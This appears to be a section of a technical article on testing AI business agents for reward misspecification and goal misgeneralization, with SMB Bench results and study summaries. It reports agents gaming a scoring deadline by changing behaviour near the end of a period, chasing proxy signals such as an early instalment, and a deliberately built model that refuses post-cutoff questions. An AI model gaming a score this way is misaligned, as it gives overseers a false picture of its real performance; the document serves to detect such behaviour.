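The simple reward of 0 or 1 seems to have helped. When the team rewarded dollars instead, a crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000. The other three runs from that morning then looked excellent by comparison, even when they trailed the original by more than $3,000. Over four updates from the same starting states, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% with the dollar reward and ended at 94% with the 0-or-1 reward.

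After only four updates, the team tested the agent for 12 quarters on a business it had never seen. The untrained version had the same instructions.

| On the unseen business | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter the agent withdrew protection from customers | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| How often its reasoning recognized that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
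| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The trained agent's results were steadier, but it was no better at inferring hidden demand. Its average profit per quarter was $1,489 higher, with a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from a decrease of about $730 to an increase of about $3,710. One supplier-shock quarter, in which the untrained agent lost $13,913 and the trained one lost $3,182, accounts for 60% of the gain. With this much noise, the team would need to run each version for about 28 quarters for a gain of that size to reach two standard errors. The drop from three large losses to one could also easily be chance.

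Results on the business that the team used for development are no clearer. The trained agent finished $1,203 ahead there, but only because one untrained run crashed and was scored −$25,000. Among completed quarters, the untrained agent was $859 ahead.

The trained agent protected customers more consistently, but this exposed another weakness in how it managed stock. It held 0.89 days of stock on average, although deliveries took 1.32 days, and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. The likely cause is an instruction to keep stock low, which the researchers had derived from other businesses.

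All six businesses are versions of one simulated trade, and the team chose how customers and suppliers react. The team also kept only changes that would cost an inattentive buyer a noticeable amount in most of the businesses. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often such changes occur in real companies, but the paired conditions and saved states are useful for testing other agents.

### Holding out later periods

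A seller can start by testing the agent on past records. The test period should come after the training period, with a gap between them as long as the feedback delay.

Suppose the attack began on day 100 and it is now day 200, so outcomes are complete for orders up to day 140. The seller trains the agent on the 30 days up to day 110 and tests it on days 111 to 140. The training data include 11 days of the attack, enough for the agent to learn to offer strict terms, and it appears to earn 4.2 per order. But an agent working on the test days would have had outcomes only for orders from day 80 or earlier, so it would have offered lenient terms and lost 2.0 per order. The seller should therefore test each day with a version of the agent trained only on outcomes that had arrived by that day.

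A language model may also have read about the test period during its original training. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their returns in two periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024, when the market rose by similar amounts. Returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. The periods could also differ in other ways, but a second test also suggests that the agents relied on memory. When the researchers altered prices, news and other inputs, 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. Not every alteration should change a prediction, but that share is high given that the alterations included replacing prices with random ones.

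Searches during a test can reveal later events too. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays several weeks of real events with a simulated clock, and the agent can retrieve only what was visible at the simulated time.

A good result shows that the agent coped with one later period, but the next may be different. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model that is an extreme case of this problem. They taught it a mixture of three behaviours, each of which was to answer questions labelled with years up to a cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse anything later. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 made the model answer those, and further training on questions labelled 2026 did the same for 2026. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, although they were of the same kind and the model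 could answer them under other labels. The team had designed the model to fail on 2027, so the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible. A seller can easily check for it by changing only the dates on stored orders.

### Reversing a regime

To find habits from an earlier regime, the seller can show the agent the same 500 orders twice, once with early-default counts from calm conditions and once with counts from an attack. It needs both versions. In SMB Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 extended its protection of customers by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters. That looks like a response to the lost orders, but in normal quarters the increase was 26 points. None of the nine models in this analysis showed a clearly larger increase when short deliveries drove customers away. (Two had protected all or nearly all their customers by day 14 and had little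 room to do more.)

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. In both a normal quarter and a customer-loss quarter of one business, Grok 4.7 concluded that nothing in its eight-day history showed shortfalls reducing later orders. This did no harm in the normal quarter, but in the customer-loss quarter, unprotected customers' orders fell to 11–20% of their usual volume.

If the seller's agent offers lenient terms in both versions, it has either kept a habit from the calm period or failed to use the counts. The seller can tell which by asking the agent to state the default rate, and then to choose terms for a rate the seller supplies. If the agent offers strict terms in both versions, it may have learned a fixed, cautious rule, which is often the better choice for this seller.

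Training on the new regime doesn't necessarily remove the old habit. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek either one coloured shape or two in sequence, then let them choose between pairs of objects. Agents often still valued features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the preferences considerably. These were small networks in simple mazes, but a seller with a simulator could run a similar test by training one copy of its agent on calm conditions and then an attack, and another on the attack first. If the two copies respond differently to unusual orders, the training history still affects the agent's decisions.

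### Extending the horizon

A longer test can reveal losses that occur after scoring ends. The seller can follow a random sample of orders for 180 days and look for an unusual rise in losses just after day 60.

Qiu and colleagues did this for hospitals, which American quality schemes often judge by deaths within 30 days of surgery. If doctors were prolonging treatment to get patients past the deadline, deaths should jump on day 31. The team compared deaths on days 26–30 with deaths on days 31–35 across 1.7 million surgical admissions to 158 hospitals, and found no significant increase at any hospital. But the test on each hospital seems to have compared five daily death rates with five others. Such a test can't give a p-value below about 0.008, and the team required 0.00029 because it was testing so many hospitals, so no hospital could have shown a significant increase. The combined survival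 curve, which shows no dramatic change around day 30, is better evidence, though it could hide a few hospitals that were prolonging treatment.

Harm that appears after a deadline doesn't by itself show that anyone delayed it. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* found that only 39% to 53% of deaths related to several kinds of cancer surgery in Japan occurred within 30 days, and that it took 120 to 150 days to capture 90% of them. Stronger evidence of deliberate delay would be a jump in harm at the deadline that moves when the deadline is changed.

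Agents that know when scoring ends may also change their behaviour near the end. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), groups of language-model agents chose how much to withdraw in each of eight periods. In the last period, Claude agents took 17.7 units more than their mid-game average. The increase was 6.0 units when they had to keep a reserve through the final period. The analysis was exploratory and, according to the paper, its standard errors are too small.

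SMB Bench counters some of this by writing off stock that won't sell and charging for 28 days of lost customer demand after the quarter closes. In its notes, the trained agent still planned to buy nothing on the last day, because later deliveries would be worthless. This is correct in a simulation that stops, but a real shop would still need stock the next morning. A tester could check whether an agent has learned to run down stock by the calendar by continuing the simulation past day 89 without telling the agent beforehand.

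Poor results over a long horizon can also come from a general lack of skill. When *CEO-Bench* (2026), another business simulator, cut its period from 500 days to 50, every model tested still ended with less cash than it started with. A seller should therefore also run a short version before blaming a failure on the long horizon.

### Breaking the early signal

To test whether the agent pursues the first instalment instead of repayment, the seller needs cases in which the agent can affect one without the other. In some, the agent could send a reminder that gets the instalment paid but doesn't change the risk of default. In others, it could lower a customer's credit limit, which makes repayment more likely but doesn't affect the instalment. An agent that sends reminders but doesn't lower credit limits is probably pursuing the instalment.

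In the test, sending the reminder must have a slight drawback, because the seller would learn nothing if it were harmless. The agent also needs enough information to know that the reminder won't help. If it believes that the old link still holds, it may send one in an honest attempt to get the customer to repay. The seller can repeat the test after telling the agent that fraudsters now pay the first instalment. If the agent still sends reminders, that would be much stronger evidence that it values the instalment for its own sake.

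A bad result can come from a flawed reward or from misgeneralization. If the instalment was part of the reward, the agent has learned what the seller rewarded, as in the onion experiment. To check whether the reward is the cause, the seller can train a second copy on final outcomes only and run the same test. If that copy also chases instalments, it has misgeneralized from a correct reward. A good result shows only that the agent isn't chasing instalments, and it may still be chasing another signal, such as a polite reply from the customer.

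### Replaying from saved states

When one of these tests fails, a replay can help find the decision that caused the failure. The seller saves the agent's full input at a given moment, including its notes, and reruns the agent from that point with one change.

Bansal and colleagues used replays to test whether agents lost money by ignoring their own advice. They picked 50 cases in which one of two OpenAI models had written that it should order more after a product ran short. The models had followed the advice in only eight. When the team replayed those episodes with the recommended orders, the value of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

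Outside a simulator, a replay shows only what the agent would decide. To estimate how the customer would have responded, the seller needs orders whose terms it set at random.

One replay is rarely enough, because a language model can make different choices from the same starting point. Four continuations from one saved morning in SMB Bench faced identical events but ended the quarter with losses between $2,725 and $3,737. The original run lost $3,632, so a tester who ran only one continuation could have concluded either that the new agent was better or that it was worse.

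The starting point also limits what a replay can test. Bansal and colleagues trained from mornings between day 60 and day 85, which left at most 30 days for consequences to appear. The agent inherited stock and customers from the earlier run, so it had no practice in building them up, which may partly explain why it held too little stock in the full test. For the seller, a replay of credit decisions has to run for at least 60 simulated days, or the defaults will come too late to be counted in the test, as they did with the reward.
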